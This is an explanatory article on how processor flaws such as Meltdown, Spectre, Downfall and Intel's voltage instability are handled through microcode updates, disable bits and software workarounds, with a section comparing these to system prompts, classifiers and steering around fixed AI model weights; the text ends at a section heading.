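# Microcode Updates, Disable Switches and Software Workarounds for Processor Flaws, Compared with the Layers Around a Fixed AI Model

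## What can and cannot change after a processor ships

A processor is the chip that runs a computer's programs, and its circuits cannot be rewired after it leaves the factory. Processors still ship with design mistakes, a few of which produce wrong results or leak secrets. Manufacturers and software makers respond by loading small corrective programs into the chip, switching features off, or rewriting other software to avoid the flaw. A patch layer is any mechanism that changes a system's behaviour while leaving the flawed part in place. Developers of AI models also use patch layers to change what a trained model does without retraining it.

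### Instructions and circuits

A program reaches the processor as a long series of instructions, such as adding two numbers, fetching a value from memory, or jumping elsewhere in the program if the last result was zero. The instruction set defines which instructions a processor accepts and what each one must do. Most PCs and servers use the x86 instruction set, which Intel and AMD share. Intel can redesign the circuits from one generation to the next and old programs will still run, provided that every instruction still gives the required result. Engineers call the state that a program can see directly *architectural* state. It includes the contents of memory and of the registers, which are small storage slots inside the processor. The state hidden from programs is called *microarchitectural* state. Meltdown and Spectre, the flaws that caused the most alarm in 2018, let programs use traces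 in this hidden state to infer data they were not allowed to read.

*Reverse Engineering x86 Processor Microcode* (Koppe, Kollenda et al., 2019) describes two ways to build the decoder, the unit that turns an instruction into electrical control signals. A hardwired decoder uses fixed logic, which is fast, but correcting a mistake after manufacture means changing the hardware, and that is too expensive for chips already sold. A microcoded decoder looks up a stored sequence of simpler steps and replays it. These sequences, called microcode, are small programs held in the processor that carry out its more complex instructions.

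Real x86 chips combine the two designs. In the AMD processors that Koppe and colleagues studied, released between 2003 and 2013, circuits alone decode common, speed-critical instructions such as arithmetic, and only rare or complicated ones pass through microcode. Microcode, the part that is easy to change, therefore handles less than half of the work.

### Errata and steppings

An erratum is a documented departure of a processor from its specification. Vendors publish lists of errata, which are long even for new products. In the July revision of the *Specification Update* for its Core Series 3 processors, Intel (2026) lists 37 errata for a chip whose first list had appeared only in April. It marks 36 of them "No Fix", meaning it has no plans to correct them. The one marked "Fixed" is a system hang that occurs when several cores wake at once and their voltage rises too slowly. Even for this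 one, Intel mentions a possible workaround in the computer's start-up software rather than a new chip. Most of the 36 are small. For example, one makes two performance counters report double the true figure, and Intel advises dividing by two. AMD (2022) publishes a similar guide for its EPYC 9004 server processors, which lists the workarounds system designers need for each revision of the chip.

The database *RemembERR* covers every public erratum for Intel Core and AMD processors from 2008 to 2022, a total of 1,128 after duplicates are merged. Of these, 49% appear only when two or more different kinds of trigger coincide, which partly explains how they get past factory testing. Some bugs survived through 11 generations of chips. The vendor suggested no workaround for 35.9% of the Intel errata and 28.1% of AMD's.

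To remove a flaw from the circuits, the manufacturer has to produce a new stepping, a revision of the chip's physical design. Linley Gwennap explained how Intel names steppings in *Microprocessor Report* in March 1995. A factory prints each layer of a chip through its own mask, which works rather like a stencil. If engineers can fix a bug by changing only the metal layers, which hold the wiring, the number in the stepping's name goes up, from A0 to A1. If they have to change every layer, the letter goes up, from A1 to B0. Either kind of stepping fixes the flaw only in chips made afterwards.

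Early versions of Intel's Pentium lost a little precision when dividing certain pairs of numbers, a flaw known as the FDIV bug. Intel corrected it in the D1 stepping of the original design and the B5 stepping of its successor. Gwennap suspected that the second correction came late because Intel had hoped to include it in a larger revision. Chips already sold kept the bug, and Smruti Sarangi, in *IEEE Micro* (2007), puts the cost of the resulting recall at $475 million. The successor's C2 stepping removed 28 bugs but left six, of which Intel planned to fix one.

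Koppe and colleagues say the FDIV affair arguably pushed manufacturers towards a cheaper remedy. Intel's Pentium Pro of 1995 and AMD's K7 of 1999 could accept microcode updates. An update is a block of replacement microcode that the processor loads into internal memory at start-up and loses at reset.

### Privilege, memory and guessing

Two groups of features matter for the flaws that these remedies have to cover. One keeps programs apart, and the other makes them fast.

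Processors separate software by privilege. The kernel, the core of the operating system, runs in a privileged mode that lets it use every instruction and reach all of memory. Ordinary programs run in user mode, with fewer rights. For example, only privileged software may read or write a model-specific register (MSR), a control register, particular to a processor family, that software uses to configure the chip.

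The processor also protects memory, which it divides into pages, typically of 4 kilobytes. The operating system keeps page tables that translate the addresses a program uses into physical locations. Each entry in these tables has a permission bit that marks a page as open to user programs or reserved for the kernel. Until 2018, the major operating systems mapped the whole kernel into every program's address space to make switching between the two faster. On Linux and Apple's OS X, the kernel's part of that space also covered all physical memory. Every program therefore had addresses for nearly everything in the machine's memory, and a single permission bit on each page kept it from reading what was reserved for the kernel.

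Processors are fast largely because they avoid waiting. A read from main memory can take several hundred clock cycles, so the processor keeps recently used data in caches, which are small, fast memories on the chip. A program can time its own reads, and a fast read indicates that the data was already in the cache. Since programs share caches, one program can sometimes use this timing to infer what data another has accessed. This is a side channel, an indirect signal, such as timing, from which someone can infer secret data.

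The processor also works ahead. It starts later instructions while earlier ones are still waiting for data (out-of-order execution). When it reaches a branch, a point where the program may go more than one way, a branch predictor guesses the path from what happened before. The processor saves its registers, continues along the guessed path, and restores the registers if the guess was wrong. This is speculative execution, and it can continue far past the branch. Kocher, Genkin and colleagues (2018) found in *Spectre Attacks* that one laptop chip could still leak data with 188 simple instructions between the branch and the read that exposed the data.

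*Spectre is here to stay* (2019) explains that when a processor discards work, it rolls back only the architectural state, and an attacker can still extract information through the microarchitectural state. In particular, anything the discarded instructions brought into the cache stays there. Designers had long assumed that the discarded work was harmless because its results never reach the program.

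### How Meltdown and Spectre leak a byte

*Meltdown* (Lipp, Schwarz and colleagues, 2018) includes a small demonstration that recovers a secret byte whose value is 84. The demonstration sets aside an array of 256 pages, one for each value from 0 to 255 that a byte can take, and clears it from the cache. The program then raises an error, and its next line reads the page whose number matches the byte. The instruction set's rules prevent that line from running, because the error diverts the program first. However, the processor has already begun executing it out of order, and although it discards the result, page 84 remains in the cache. Timing one read from each page then identifies the byte, because only the read from page 84 is fast.

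Meltdown, Spectre v1 and Spectre v2 can all end with this timing step, but they differ in how the attacker gets the processor to read a forbidden byte.

**Meltdown** reads kernel memory from an ordinary program. When the attacker's program requests a byte at a kernel address, the processor looks up the data and checks the permission bit at the same time. On vulnerable Intel chips, the next few instructions can run with the forbidden value before the processor blocks the access. Those instructions touch the page of the array that matches the value. The processor then discards their results, and the attacker times reads of the array to find which page was touched. The attack does not require a wrong branch prediction. *Spectre Returns! Speculation Attacks using the Return Stack Buffer* (2018) attributes the flaw to the late permission check. Lipp and colleagues read memory at up to 503 kilobytes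 per second with about 0.02% errors, and recovered saved passwords from a running Firefox browser. They could not leak kernel memory on AMD or ARM chips, but their small demonstration worked there, and they said a faster version of the attack might succeed.

**Spectre v1** makes a processor act on a request before a program's safety check has finished. Suppose a program holds a list of 16 items and returns item number *x* after checking that *x* is within the list. The attacker first requests several legitimate items, which trains the branch predictor to expect the check to pass. The attacker then requests an *x* far outside the list, chosen to point to a secret elsewhere in the program's memory. If the length of the list is not in the cache, the check has to wait. Meanwhile, the processor reads the secret and uses it to choose which location in a second array to load into the cache. The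 check then fails, but the change to the cache remains. Kocher and colleagues read about 10 kilobytes per second this way with unoptimised code. They also wrote a version in JavaScript, the language of web pages, that read private memory of the browser process running it.

**Spectre v2** abuses indirect branches, which are jumps whose destination the processor must first fetch from a register or from memory. For example, a sorting routine uses one to call a comparison function supplied by the programmer. Until the destination arrives, the processor predicts it from earlier jumps, and on the chips that Kocher and colleagues tested, one program's jumps could influence the predictions for another. The attacker's program repeatedly jumps to a chosen address. The victim's next indirect branch then speculatively jumps to the same address in the victim's own memory, where suitable code reads a secret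 and leaves a trace in the cache. The attack doesn't require a bug in the victim's software. Kocher and colleagues found the code they needed in a standard Windows library.

These differences determine which remedies can work. Removing kernel memory from a program's address map largely prevents Meltdown but does nothing about Spectre, in which the victim reads memory it is allowed to read. Lipp and colleagues suggested two possible hardware fixes for Meltdown. The processor could make every fetch wait for its permission check, which would slow it considerably, or kernel and user memory could occupy fixed halves of the address range, so that the address alone would reveal a violation. They found no documentation showing whether a microcode update could fix Meltdown or whether new hardware was needed. Kocher and colleagues regarded any software or microcode countermeasure for Spectre as a stopgap.

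### Four places for a fix

After a processor is sold, a correction can go into its microcode, its control bits, the operating system, or the compiled code of individual programs.

Microcode is closest to the circuits, and the vendor controls it almost completely. Intel and AMD write the updates for their own chips and sign them cryptographically so that outsiders cannot supply substitutes. The motherboard's firmware (the software that starts the computer) or the operating system loads the update each time the computer starts, and match registers inside the chip divert execution to it. Owners depend on others, usually the computer's maker or the operating system's publisher, to deliver the update.

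Power is more divided with control bits, because the vendor decides at the design stage which bits exist, but firmware or the operating system sets them. A disable bit, or "chicken bit" in engineers' slang, turns off or alters one hardware feature. NetBSD's *History log of /src/sys/arch/x86/x86/errata.c*, the change record of a free operating system, records a typical case from April 2012. Some AMD processors could update the stack pointer incorrectly, so a program might lose track of where its working data was. The developers followed AMD's suggestion and set one bit in a model-specific register. AMD's documentation marked that bit as "reserved" and described the register for only one of the two affected processor families, so outsiders would have had little reason to try the bit without AMD's suggestion.

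Operating-system developers can change how the kernel lays out memory or what it does when it switches between programs. Microsoft and Apple decide on these changes for their own systems, and Linux developers and distributors decide for theirs. They can act without the chip maker's permission, though in practice they need information from it. Kernel page-table isolation (KPTI), the main defense against Meltdown, is one such change.

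Compiled code is the most scattered of the four. A compiler translates a programmer's source text into instructions, and its developers can make it avoid a dangerous sequence, as they did with retpoline, a replacement for the indirect branches that Spectre v2 exploits. Intel's *Retpoline*, a technical guide updated in 2022, lists five conditions that a Spectre v2 attack needs, including a secret to steal and a branch that the attacker can mislead. Retpoline stops the attack by removing only that branch. But a program is protected only after its publisher rebuilds it with the new compiler and redistributes it, so a company that no longer has the source code of an old application cannot use this remedy.

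A single flaw may need fixes in several of these places. Intel's *Affected Processors*, a table of security flaws and remedies for each chip, includes a branch-prediction weakness named Indirect Target Selection. On the server chip Cooper Lake, one form of it requires a microcode update and two others require software changes. The table's key also has entries for combined remedies, such as "MCU + Software" for a flaw that requires both a microcode update and new software. Another entry marks flaws that Intel does not plan to mitigate.

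### The fixed part of an AI model

A large language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots, also has a part that normally stays the same while in use. This part is its weights, the numbers learned in training that determine how the model computes its output. Large models have many billions of them. The model turns the text it receives into lists of numbers, combines these with the weights through a series of layers, and calculates a probability for each possible next piece of text. If the weights produce bad behavior, such as explaining how to make a poison, the developer can train the model further and release new weights, or keep the existing weights and change something around them.

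Three such changes are common. A system prompt is text that the developer or operator places before the user's input to set the model's behaviour, such as an instruction to discuss only the company's products. A classifier is a separate model or a small detector that checks inputs, outputs or internal states and can block a response. Activation steering changes the model's internal values while it runs, without changing the weights, usually by adding a vector (a list of numbers) to the values passed between two layers.

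Processors and fixed AI models are comparable because engineers change the behaviour of both by working around a part that stays the same. A system prompt resembles a control setting, a classifier resembles a check that the operating system adds, and steering intervenes in the middle of a computation much as a microcode update does. These layers sit in similar places, but they may not work in similar ways. Physics and cost prevent engineers from changing a chip's circuits after it is sold, whereas a company that runs a model on its own servers can replace the weights whenever it has better ones. It loses that freedom once it publishes the weights for download, because it cannot recall the copies.

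## How a microcode update changes an instruction

The microcode built into a processor is permanent. Koppe and colleagues polished and etched an AMD Sempron 3100+ down to its seventh layer and photographed the microcode memory with an electron microscope. Each bit was a metal contact that the factory had attached to one of two neighbouring wires, so no update can change it. An update instead writes new steps into a second, much smaller memory and makes the processor switch to them when it reaches the faulty ones.

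### From one instruction to a series of steps

A single step of microcode is called a microinstruction. It carries the control signals that the processor's units need for one clock cycle, for example to add the contents of two registers. AMD's K8 and K10 processors, which Koppe and colleagues studied, store microinstructions in groups of three called triads. Each triad also has a sequence word, which either gives the location of the next triad or marks the end of the instruction.

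When the processor reaches a microcoded instruction, it computes a starting address from the instruction's bytes. A unit called the microcode sequencer fetches the triad at that address and the ones that follow until a sequence word marks the end. The faster hardware decoder pauses in the meantime. Microcode also runs on errors such as a division by zero or a request for a page that the program is not allowed to use.

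The instruction `rdrand`, which gives a program a random number, shows what such a sequence looks like. In *CustomProcessingUnit*, Borrello, Easdon and colleagues traced it on Goldmont, a low-power Intel design, and found ten microinstructions. The sequence begins at address 0x0428 and soon jumps to 0x1861. (The prefix 0x marks a hexadecimal, or base-16, number, which uses the letters a to f for 10 to 15.) At 0x1866 the processor reads a number from its random-number hardware. The remaining steps copy the number into the register the program named and set a flag to show whether the request succeeded. To change what `rdrand` does, an update has to interrupt this sequence, most naturally at its first address.

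### Match registers and patch memory

In September 1997 Gwennap described how microcode updates work in Intel's P6 processors, the family that includes the Pentium Pro and Pentium II. Intel had meant the update feature only for debugging its prototypes. After paying for the Pentium's FDIV bug, it decided to make the feature usable in computers customers already owned.

A P6 chip has a small patch memory that holds up to 60 microinstructions. It also has several match registers, which can each hold one microcode address. While the sequencer works through the read-only microcode, the chip compares the current address with those in the match registers. If one matches, the chip takes one cycle to perform a trap (an automatic diversion) and continues from the patch memory.

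The code that Intel supplies for this memory has two parts. The first is an initialisation routine, which runs once, as soon as the chip has loaded the update. It can change some of the processor's settings, and it fills the match registers if the update needs them. The second part is the patches, which stay in the patch memory while the computer is on. A typical patch replaces a section of the original microcode, carries out the operation correctly, and jumps back to the original sequence just after the faulty part.

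Intel confirmed to Gwennap that the P6 had more than one match register but would not say how many. The best public account of the details covers AMD's K8 and K10, because those chips accept microcode that AMD has not signed, which let Koppe and colleagues write their own updates and watch the results. They had no list of which addresses belonged to which instruction, so they wrote a patch that always crashed the machine. They set a match register to one address, ran an instruction, and checked whether the machine crashed. If it did, that instruction used the triad at that address. They repeated this for every address, using three test computers that other machines restarted after each crash.

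### A worked address

K8 and K10 chips have eight match registers, numbered 0 to 7. The patch memory's addresses start where the read-only memory's addresses end. Each match register corresponds to a fixed location in the patch memory, at an offset of twice the register's number.

Koppe and colleagues give an example in which the read-only microcode fills addresses 0x000 to 0xbff. Each address holds one triad, which makes 3,072 triads. The patch memory then starts at 0xc00, and the destination for register *i* is

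0xc00 + 2*i*.

For register 3 this gives 0xc00 + 6, or 0xc06. Suppose the triad at 0x7e5 contains a mistake and an update has put 0x7e5 into register 3. The sequencer works through the instruction until it reaches 0x7e5. That address matches register 3, so the sequencer fetches the triad at 0xc06 instead. The replacement steps run, and their last sequence word sends the sequencer back to 0x7e6, where the original microcode resumes. For the program that issued the instruction, the only differences are the corrected result and perhaps a short delay.

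The fixed spacing between entry points limits the room for each patch. The patch for register 3 can hold two triads, or six microinstructions, before it reaches register 4's entry point at 0xc08. If register 4 is also in use, a longer patch has to branch to a free part of the patch memory.

The numbers are slightly different on a real K8. *An Exploratory Analysis of Microcode as a Building Block for System Defenses* (Kollenda, Koppe and colleagues, 2018) reports 3,840 triads of read-only microcode. The patch memory begins at 0xf00, so register 3 leads to 0xf06. The patch memory holds 32 triads, and entry points take up half of them if all eight registers are in use.

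Goldmont is more flexible. Borrello and colleagues found that each of its match registers stores both the address to intercept and the destination, so whoever writes a patch can choose where the patch starts. They diverted `rdrand` from 0x0428 to the beginning of the patch memory, at 0x7c00. Their patch filled two registers with the text "Hello World!" instead of a random number.

### The jump back

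A patch cannot return directly to the triad it intercepted, because the match register still holds that triad's address and the sequencer would jump back to the patch in an endless loop. This often isn't a problem for vendors, whose patches are meant to skip the faulty triad, but it is for anyone who wants to add a step to an instruction and keep everything it did before.

Koppe and colleagues ran into this problem with `div`, the instruction that divides whole numbers. They searched its microcode for a triad they could leave out without visibly changing the answer, and found one at 0x7e5. Their patch ran in place of that triad and then returned to 0x7e6. Because this point is in the middle of the calculation, the patch had to preserve the half-finished results in the registers. For other instructions, they avoided the return by reimplementing the whole operation in the patch memory, which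 takes more space.

Borrello and colleagues used a different method for their traces. Their patch recorded the time, erased its own match register, and then returned to the original address. This works well for measurement, where one run is enough, but not for a lasting correction, because the patch no longer triggers after its first run.

The detour slows only the patched instruction. Kollenda and colleagues changed `rdtsc`, which reads the processor's cycle counter, to return a less precise value and make timing attacks harder. Its execution time rose from 7 cycles to 15. They also added a check to `shrd`, which shifts bits from one register into another, and its time rose from 2 cycles to 8. A program would hardly slow down if it used the patched instruction occasionally, but it could slow down a great deal if it ran the instruction in a tight loop.

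A microcode patch has almost complete control over the instructions it can change. Wang, Nikolaev and Ravindran (2025), in *reInstruct*, replaced the microcode of `rdrand` on a Goldmont chip with a single microinstruction that reads memory without checking permissions. An ordinary program could then use `rdrand` to read the kernel's memory. The researchers used it to capture a password while another user was typing it, and the operating system had nothing to log. They first had to unlock the chip through a flaw in Intel's firmware, because Intel's processors normally reject updates that Intel has not signed.

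### Where a patch stops

The clearest limit is that match registers compare microcode addresses, and an instruction that the circuits decode directly has no such address. Kollenda and colleagues wanted to build a shadow stack, a protected second copy of a program's return addresses that would expose an attacker who altered the first copy. They gave up because the K8 decodes the ordinary return instruction in hardware. They saw signs that a patch might be able to intercept every instruction, but they could not find out how, and AMD did not reply to them. Gwennap thought this limit less serious than it sounds, because simple instructions are the least likely to contain mistakes and manufacturers test them the most heavily.

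Space is the next constraint. The figures below show how much room three designs provide.

| Processor | Patch memory | Match registers | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intel P6 | 60 microinstructions | more than one | Gwennap |
| AMD K8 | 32 triads (96 microinstructions) | 8 | Kollenda and colleagues and Koppe and colleagues |
| Intel Goldmont | 128 triads (384 microinstructions) | 64 | Borrello and colleagues |

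Wang and colleagues report 32 match registers on Goldmont. On either count, the newer chip has far more room than the older ones, but its patch memory is still only 1.6% of the size of its read-only microcode, compared with 0.8% on the K8.

Patch memory is small because it must be rewritable, and rewritable memory takes up more of the chip than read-only memory. On the K8, the 32 triads of patch memory take up about as much space as 256 triads of read-only microcode. Patches also fill this memory quickly, because each K8 microinstruction can carry only 16 bits of fixed data, and loading one 64-bit number takes eight microinstructions. When Kollenda and colleagues wrote a patch to make the K8 verify its own updates, the standard cipher AES would not fit, so they used a weaker one, TEA.

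Older chips have the least room for new patches. Each time Intel produced a new stepping of the P6, it moved the existing corrections into the read-only microcode, so the new stepping started with an empty patch memory. The earliest steppings had to carry every correction as a patch, and Gwennap warned that they might run out of room. He expected people to find fewer new bugs before that happened.

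Other faults lie outside the microcode itself. Microcode controls the arithmetic units, the memory system and other parts of the chip. If one of these parts responds wrongly to correct signals, new microcode can help only by avoiding that part. If the fault arises where no microcode runs, as in the bus interface that connects the processor to the rest of the computer, there may be nothing to intercept. Microcode also runs only when something triggers it, and Kollenda and colleagues knew of no way to make a patch run at regular intervals, for example to watch for a fault that develops slowly.

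### What Intel said about its own bugs

Intel admitted to Gwennap in 1997 that patchable microcode could not have fixed the FDIV bug, the Pentium's division error. FDIV was a microcoded instruction, so a match register could presumably have intercepted it, but a patch also has to produce the right answer with the circuits on the chip and fit in the space available for patches.

Just after the Pentium II launched, Intel learned of a second problem, this time with FIST, an instruction that stores a decimal number as a whole number. Although the P6 had patchable microcode by then, Intel offered a software workaround after a long investigation and would not say whether microcode could have fixed the bug. Gwennap inferred that the patch would have been too large for the memory or would have left too little room for later ones. His guess suggests that a vendor has to limit how much patch memory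 each fix uses.

The initialisation routine can work around some bugs that no replacement sequence could fix. The P6 has a register that can turn off features such as branch prediction and certain buffers. If one of these features is faulty, the routine can disable it, and the processor works correctly but often more slowly. Gwennap concluded that, even with this option, a large majority of bugs could not be addressed by an update. Intel said it had used the update feature to fix a handful of P6 bugs, a small percentage of its published errata.

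These figures are old, and Goldmont has several times as much patch space as the P6. Borrello and colleagues also found that a Goldmont update is a list of commands. Some write to the patch memory and match registers, and others send settings to units elsewhere in the chip, much as the P6's initialisation routine did. Later updates have therefore been able to deal with some serious flaws, including Downfall.

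### Downfall: a leak that microcode could block

Downfall, a flaw in Intel processors, became public on 8 August 2023. Moghimi (2023) reported in *Downfall* that Intel's Core processors from the 6th to the 11th generation could leak data between programs, and that affected processors had been on sale since 2014. The cause was an instruction called gather, which collects values from scattered places in memory into a vector register, a wide register that holds several numbers at once.

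*GDS*, the Linux kernel documentation's page on gather data sampling, explains how the data leaks. The attacker runs a gather instruction that will fail, for example because it asks for a forbidden address. Before the processor handles the error, it may fill the destination with old data from its internal vector registers. That data can come from another program, the kernel, or another customer's virtual machine on the same server. The attacker's next instructions leave a trace of the stolen value in the cache, and the attacker recovers the value by timing memory accesses, as in Meltdown. Moghimi took two weeks to build an attack that stole encryption keys from OpenSSL, a widely used security library.

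Intel's microcode update stops later instructions from receiving a gather's results while they are still provisional. The stale data stays in the internal registers, but the attacker can no longer read it this way. The update turns this protection on by default. Microsoft told Windows users to install the update and said they needed to do nothing else.

The protection makes gather slower. Intel warned that some workloads could lose up to 50% of their performance. Larabel (2023), in *Initial Benchmarks Of The Intel Downfall Mitigation Performance Impact*, tested three systems the day after the disclosure, and Tom's Hardware's *Intel's Downfall Mitigations Drop Performance Up to 39%, Tests Show* summarised the results. OSPRay, a program that renders images by tracing rays of light, slowed the most. It ran up to 34% slower on a pair of Xeon Platinum 8380 server chips, up to 33% slower on a Xeon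 Gold 6226R, and between 19% and 39% slower on a Core i7-1165G7 laptop chip. Another graphics library, OpenVKL, lost about 6% on the Platinum pair and 11% on the laptop chip. Some AI programs lost up to 20%.

These numbers probably overstate the slowdown for most users, since Larabel was reporting the programs in which he had found an effect. Red Hat's *Gather Data Sampling vulnerability (GDS)* describes a significant slowdown in a test designed to be the worst case, but only low single-digit percentages in more realistic programs that use gather. Larabel also pointed out that this fix can slow a program that only calculates, if it gathers often enough, whereas many earlier security fixes slowed programs that often call on the kernel, for instance to read files.

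Intel therefore included an opt-out in the update, a control bit that disables the protection. A Linux administrator can set it with the start-up option `gather_data_sampling=off`. Microsoft offered no such option on Windows. Red Hat regarded opting out as reasonable only after a careful risk analysis, for example on a single-user machine that runs no untrusted code. Moghimi called it a bad idea even for people whose own programs never use gather, because the attacker supplies the gather. The victim only has to use vector registers, which modern processors do even when copying memory. TechTarget's *Google unveils 'Downfall' attacks, vulnerability in Intel chips* quotes an Intel spokesperson's reply that the attack would be very complex to carry out outside a laboratory. Moghimi's argument seems stronger for shared servers, where strangers run code side by side, but Red Hat's exception is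 reasonable for a machine that runs only its owner's simulations.

On a shared server, a customer whose virtual machine could change the control bit could switch the protection off, steal another customer's data, and switch it back on. The Linux documentation therefore tells operators to deny guest virtual machines this control. A second bit locks the protection on until the next reset.

As a fallback on computers without the new microcode, Linux can disable AVX, the family of vector instructions that includes gather. This stops the leak but also removes many harmless instructions, and programs that do not properly check whether AVX is available will break. A microcode update can change the leaking instruction without affecting the rest of AVX.

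### Voltage instability: damage that microcode could not undo

Owners of Intel's 13th and 14th generation Core desktop processors reported repeated crashes and hangs. In September 2024, *Intel Core 13th and 14th Gen Desktop Instability Root Cause Update*, by Intel employee Hannaford, traced the problem to a circuit that distributes the clock signal inside each core. High voltage and temperature aged this circuit and distorted the signal's timing. Intel called the result "Vmin shift" because the minimum voltage at which the chip would run reliably had risen.

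Hannaford listed four conditions that could cause it, three of which involved Intel's own microcode. Microcode controls how the chip carries out instructions, and it also helps set the chip's speed and how much voltage the chip requests.

- Some motherboards supplied more power than Intel's guidance allowed. Intel asked owners to use its default settings.
- A microcode algorithm let Core i9 chips keep running at high speeds when they were already hot. Update 0x125 corrected this in June 2024.
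- Another algorithm requested high voltages too often and for too long. Update 0x129 addressed it in August 2024.
- Microcode and the motherboard's firmware together requested raised voltages while the chip was idle or lightly loaded. Update 0x12B, released in September 2024, dealt with this and included the two earlier corrections.

In one respect this was an ideal case for an update, because much of the fault lay in code that Intel could replace. Intel also compared 0x12B with 0x125 on a Core i9-14900K and found no difference in speed beyond the normal variation between runs. These were Intel's own tests on one model, but there is little reason to expect lower voltage requests to cause the kind of slowdown that Downfall's fix did.

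However, the voltage had already damaged the circuit in some chips, and new microcode could not repair it. PC Gamer's *Intel has no plans to recall those crashing 13th and 14th gen* quotes an Intel spokesman as saying the company was confident that the patch would be "an effective preventative solution" for processors in service. He thought it might make affected chips somewhat more stable, but he directed their owners to customer support. Intel also extended its warranty, and badly worn processors had to be replaced.

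Intel took several attempts to prevent the damage. It had described 0x129 as only a partial mitigation, and 0x12B was not the last update. In 2025 Intel released 0x12F after investigating a limited number of reports about computers that had run continuously for days under light load. It said that the root cause was unchanged and that it had again measured no loss of speed. Timing matters more for these updates than for a fix to a security flaw like Downfall. A late update closes Downfall's leak as completely as an early one, but it cannot reverse wear that a chip has already accumulated. Intel required owners to load 0x12B through new motherboard firmware, which it expected to take several weeks to reach them. Until they installed it, their processors could keep requesting the harmful voltages.

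## How updates are signed, loaded and withdrawn

Many microcode updates reach processors through motherboard makers, as Intel's voltage fixes had to, and others arrive with the operating system. A delay on either route leaves the processor running its old microcode. A weakness in how the processor checks the vendor's signature can allow it to load someone else's microcode.

### Two delivery routes

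In February 2026 Intel disclosed a minor flaw in the microcode of many of its processors, from the 10th generation of Core onwards. Intel (2026) told owners to install their computer maker's latest firmware and put the update files in a public repository. Linux distributors package files like these for their users, and Microsoft builds microcode updates into Windows.

Updates often take months to arrive through firmware. AMD bundles its microcode with other start-up code and sends the bundle to computer makers, who build it into new firmware for each model. In a May bulletin, AMD (2026) lists a flaw that could let an attacker bypass a barrier against speculative execution. Server makers received the fix for EPYC 9004 chips on 18 December 2024. Makers of other equipment received the fix for the embedded version of these chips on 2 February 2026, more than 13 months later.

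Chen and Ahn (2014) write in *Security Analysis of x86 Processor Microcode* that most operating systems also load microcode because few people install available firmware updates. Operating systems can supply microcode to boards whose makers have stopped issuing firmware, but their coverage is also incomplete. Chen and Ahn found only three AMD updates in Windows 7 Service Pack 1, but many more for Intel chips.

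Some old computers get no updates by either route, because the chip maker has stopped writing them. Intel's *microcode revision guidance* (2019) has a section for products with no planned updates. Other computers get only part of an update. According to Intel's *Microcode Update Guidance*, some components work only if the firmware loads them, so an operating system that loads the same file later will not activate them.

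### One write to a register

Each update fits only certain chips. Intel names its Linux update files after the processor's family, model and stepping, so the file 06-55-04 is for family 6, model 0x55, stepping 4. In the copy that Intel's guidance uses as an example, the header gives revision 0x02000065 and the date 5 September 2019.

The loading software first compares the revision in the file with the one already in the processor. If the file is newer, the software copies it into main memory and writes its address to a model-specific register (0x79 on Intel chips, 0xc0010020 on AMD chips). This write makes the processor fetch the update, check it and copy it into the patch memory.

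The check relies on a digital signature. The vendor computes a hash of the update, a short number that serves as a fingerprint of its contents, and signs the hash with a private key that only the vendor has. The processor recomputes the hash from the file it received and uses the vendor's public key to confirm that the signature matches. If someone has changed the file, the hash should differ and the processor should reject the update. Chen and Ahn report that Intel's newer updates carry this kind of signature, made with the RSA method and a 2,048-bit key. Intel also encrypts the contents, so outsiders can't easily tell what an update does.

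Chen and Ahn measured about 21 million clock cycles, or several thousandths of a second, for one update on an AMD FX-4100, whose updates are encrypted. An AMD A8-3850, which uses unencrypted updates, needed only about 1,100 cycles.

Finally, the software must check whether the update took effect, because a processor may finish the register write without an error and still ignore the update. The software clears register 0x8b, runs the `cpuid` instruction, which makes the processor put its current revision number in that register, and reads the result. If the number matches the one in the update file, the update has loaded.

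### Starting again after every reset

A reset empties the patch memory, so the update has to be loaded again before the flaws it corrects cause problems. On recent Intel platforms, the processor can do this by itself before the firmware runs its first instruction, using a table in the firmware's storage chip to find the update.

Loading microcode early in startup has become necessary. *Microcode updates*, a guide from the open-source firmware project coreboot, says that Core 2 processors could start without an update but were unstable, whereas newer platforms can hardly start without one. Some need the update before they can set up main memory. The guide adds that Intel defines a processor as the silicon together with its microcode update, and considers a chip without the update to be running outside its specification.

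When the operating system takes over, it loads its own microcode revision if that is newer than the firmware's. Linux keeps its microcode in the small bundle of files it reads at the very beginning of start-up. It also holds a copy in memory, because it must reload the update when the processor wakes from sleep.

An update generally lasts only as long as some piece of software keeps supplying it. If an owner reinstalls an old operating system on an old board, the processor's old bugs return. However, some parts of an Intel update take effect only after the next restart, and a restart doesn't undo every change an update has made to the processor's state.

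### Loading on a running machine

Server operators don't like restarts because they interrupt customers' work, so Linux can also load microcode while programs are running. Its developers call this late loading, as opposed to early loading at start-up. The register write is the same, but the processor is busy with other work, which creates two problems.

Many processor cores run two hardware threads. Each such core works on two streams of instructions at once and appears to the operating system as two processors. Yu, Petkov and Raj, in *The Linux Microcode Loader*, explain that both threads share one microcode engine, so when one thread loads an update, the other receives it in the middle of whatever it was doing. If the second thread is executing an instruction that the update changes, the result is unpredictable. Microcode also simulates some model-specific registers, and these briefly cease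 to exist during the update. A thread that tries to use one at that moment gets an error, as though the chip had never had such a register. (The coreboot guide says that each thread has its own microcode. Intel's guidance agrees with Yu and colleagues that the threads share it, and Intel designs the chips.)

Linux deals with this by halting all other work. One thread on each core loads the update while the other hardware threads wait in a simple loop. This keeps ordinary interrupts away, but a few kinds of event can still pull a thread out of the loop. Yu and colleagues worry little about interrupts that hand control to the firmware, because the processor stops the second thread at the first instruction of the firmware's routine. They are more concerned about non-maskable interrupts, which software can't block in the usual way, and hardware error reports. On some Intel machines, such a report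 goes to every thread, and the computer shuts down if any thread fails to respond.

A late update may also change the processor's features while software is using them. Suppose a computer runs revision 1 and its operator loads revision 3. If revision 2 removed a register, any running program that still uses that register will fail. This can't happen at start-up, because no program has yet checked which features the chip has. A late update may add a feature that goes unused, because the operating system checked for features hours or weeks earlier.

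Intel says its updates generally don't remove anything that running software relies on, and that it will generally announce exceptions. Yu and colleagues answer that there is basically no way to declare a particular update safe for late loading. Their position seems stronger, because a program that loads updates automatically can't act on an announcement. Linux stopped enabling late loading by default in version 5.19, though administrators who need it can still turn it on.

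Operators increasingly want to update machines without stopping them, but updates have grown, and a long pause while every thread waits can make a system unstable. Intel's *Runtime Microcode Update* (2023) describes a design for future processors that lets software copy and check most of the update in the background while programs continue, so the final write is much shorter. On some chips, one write will update every core in the machine.

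### January 2018: Intel withdraws an update

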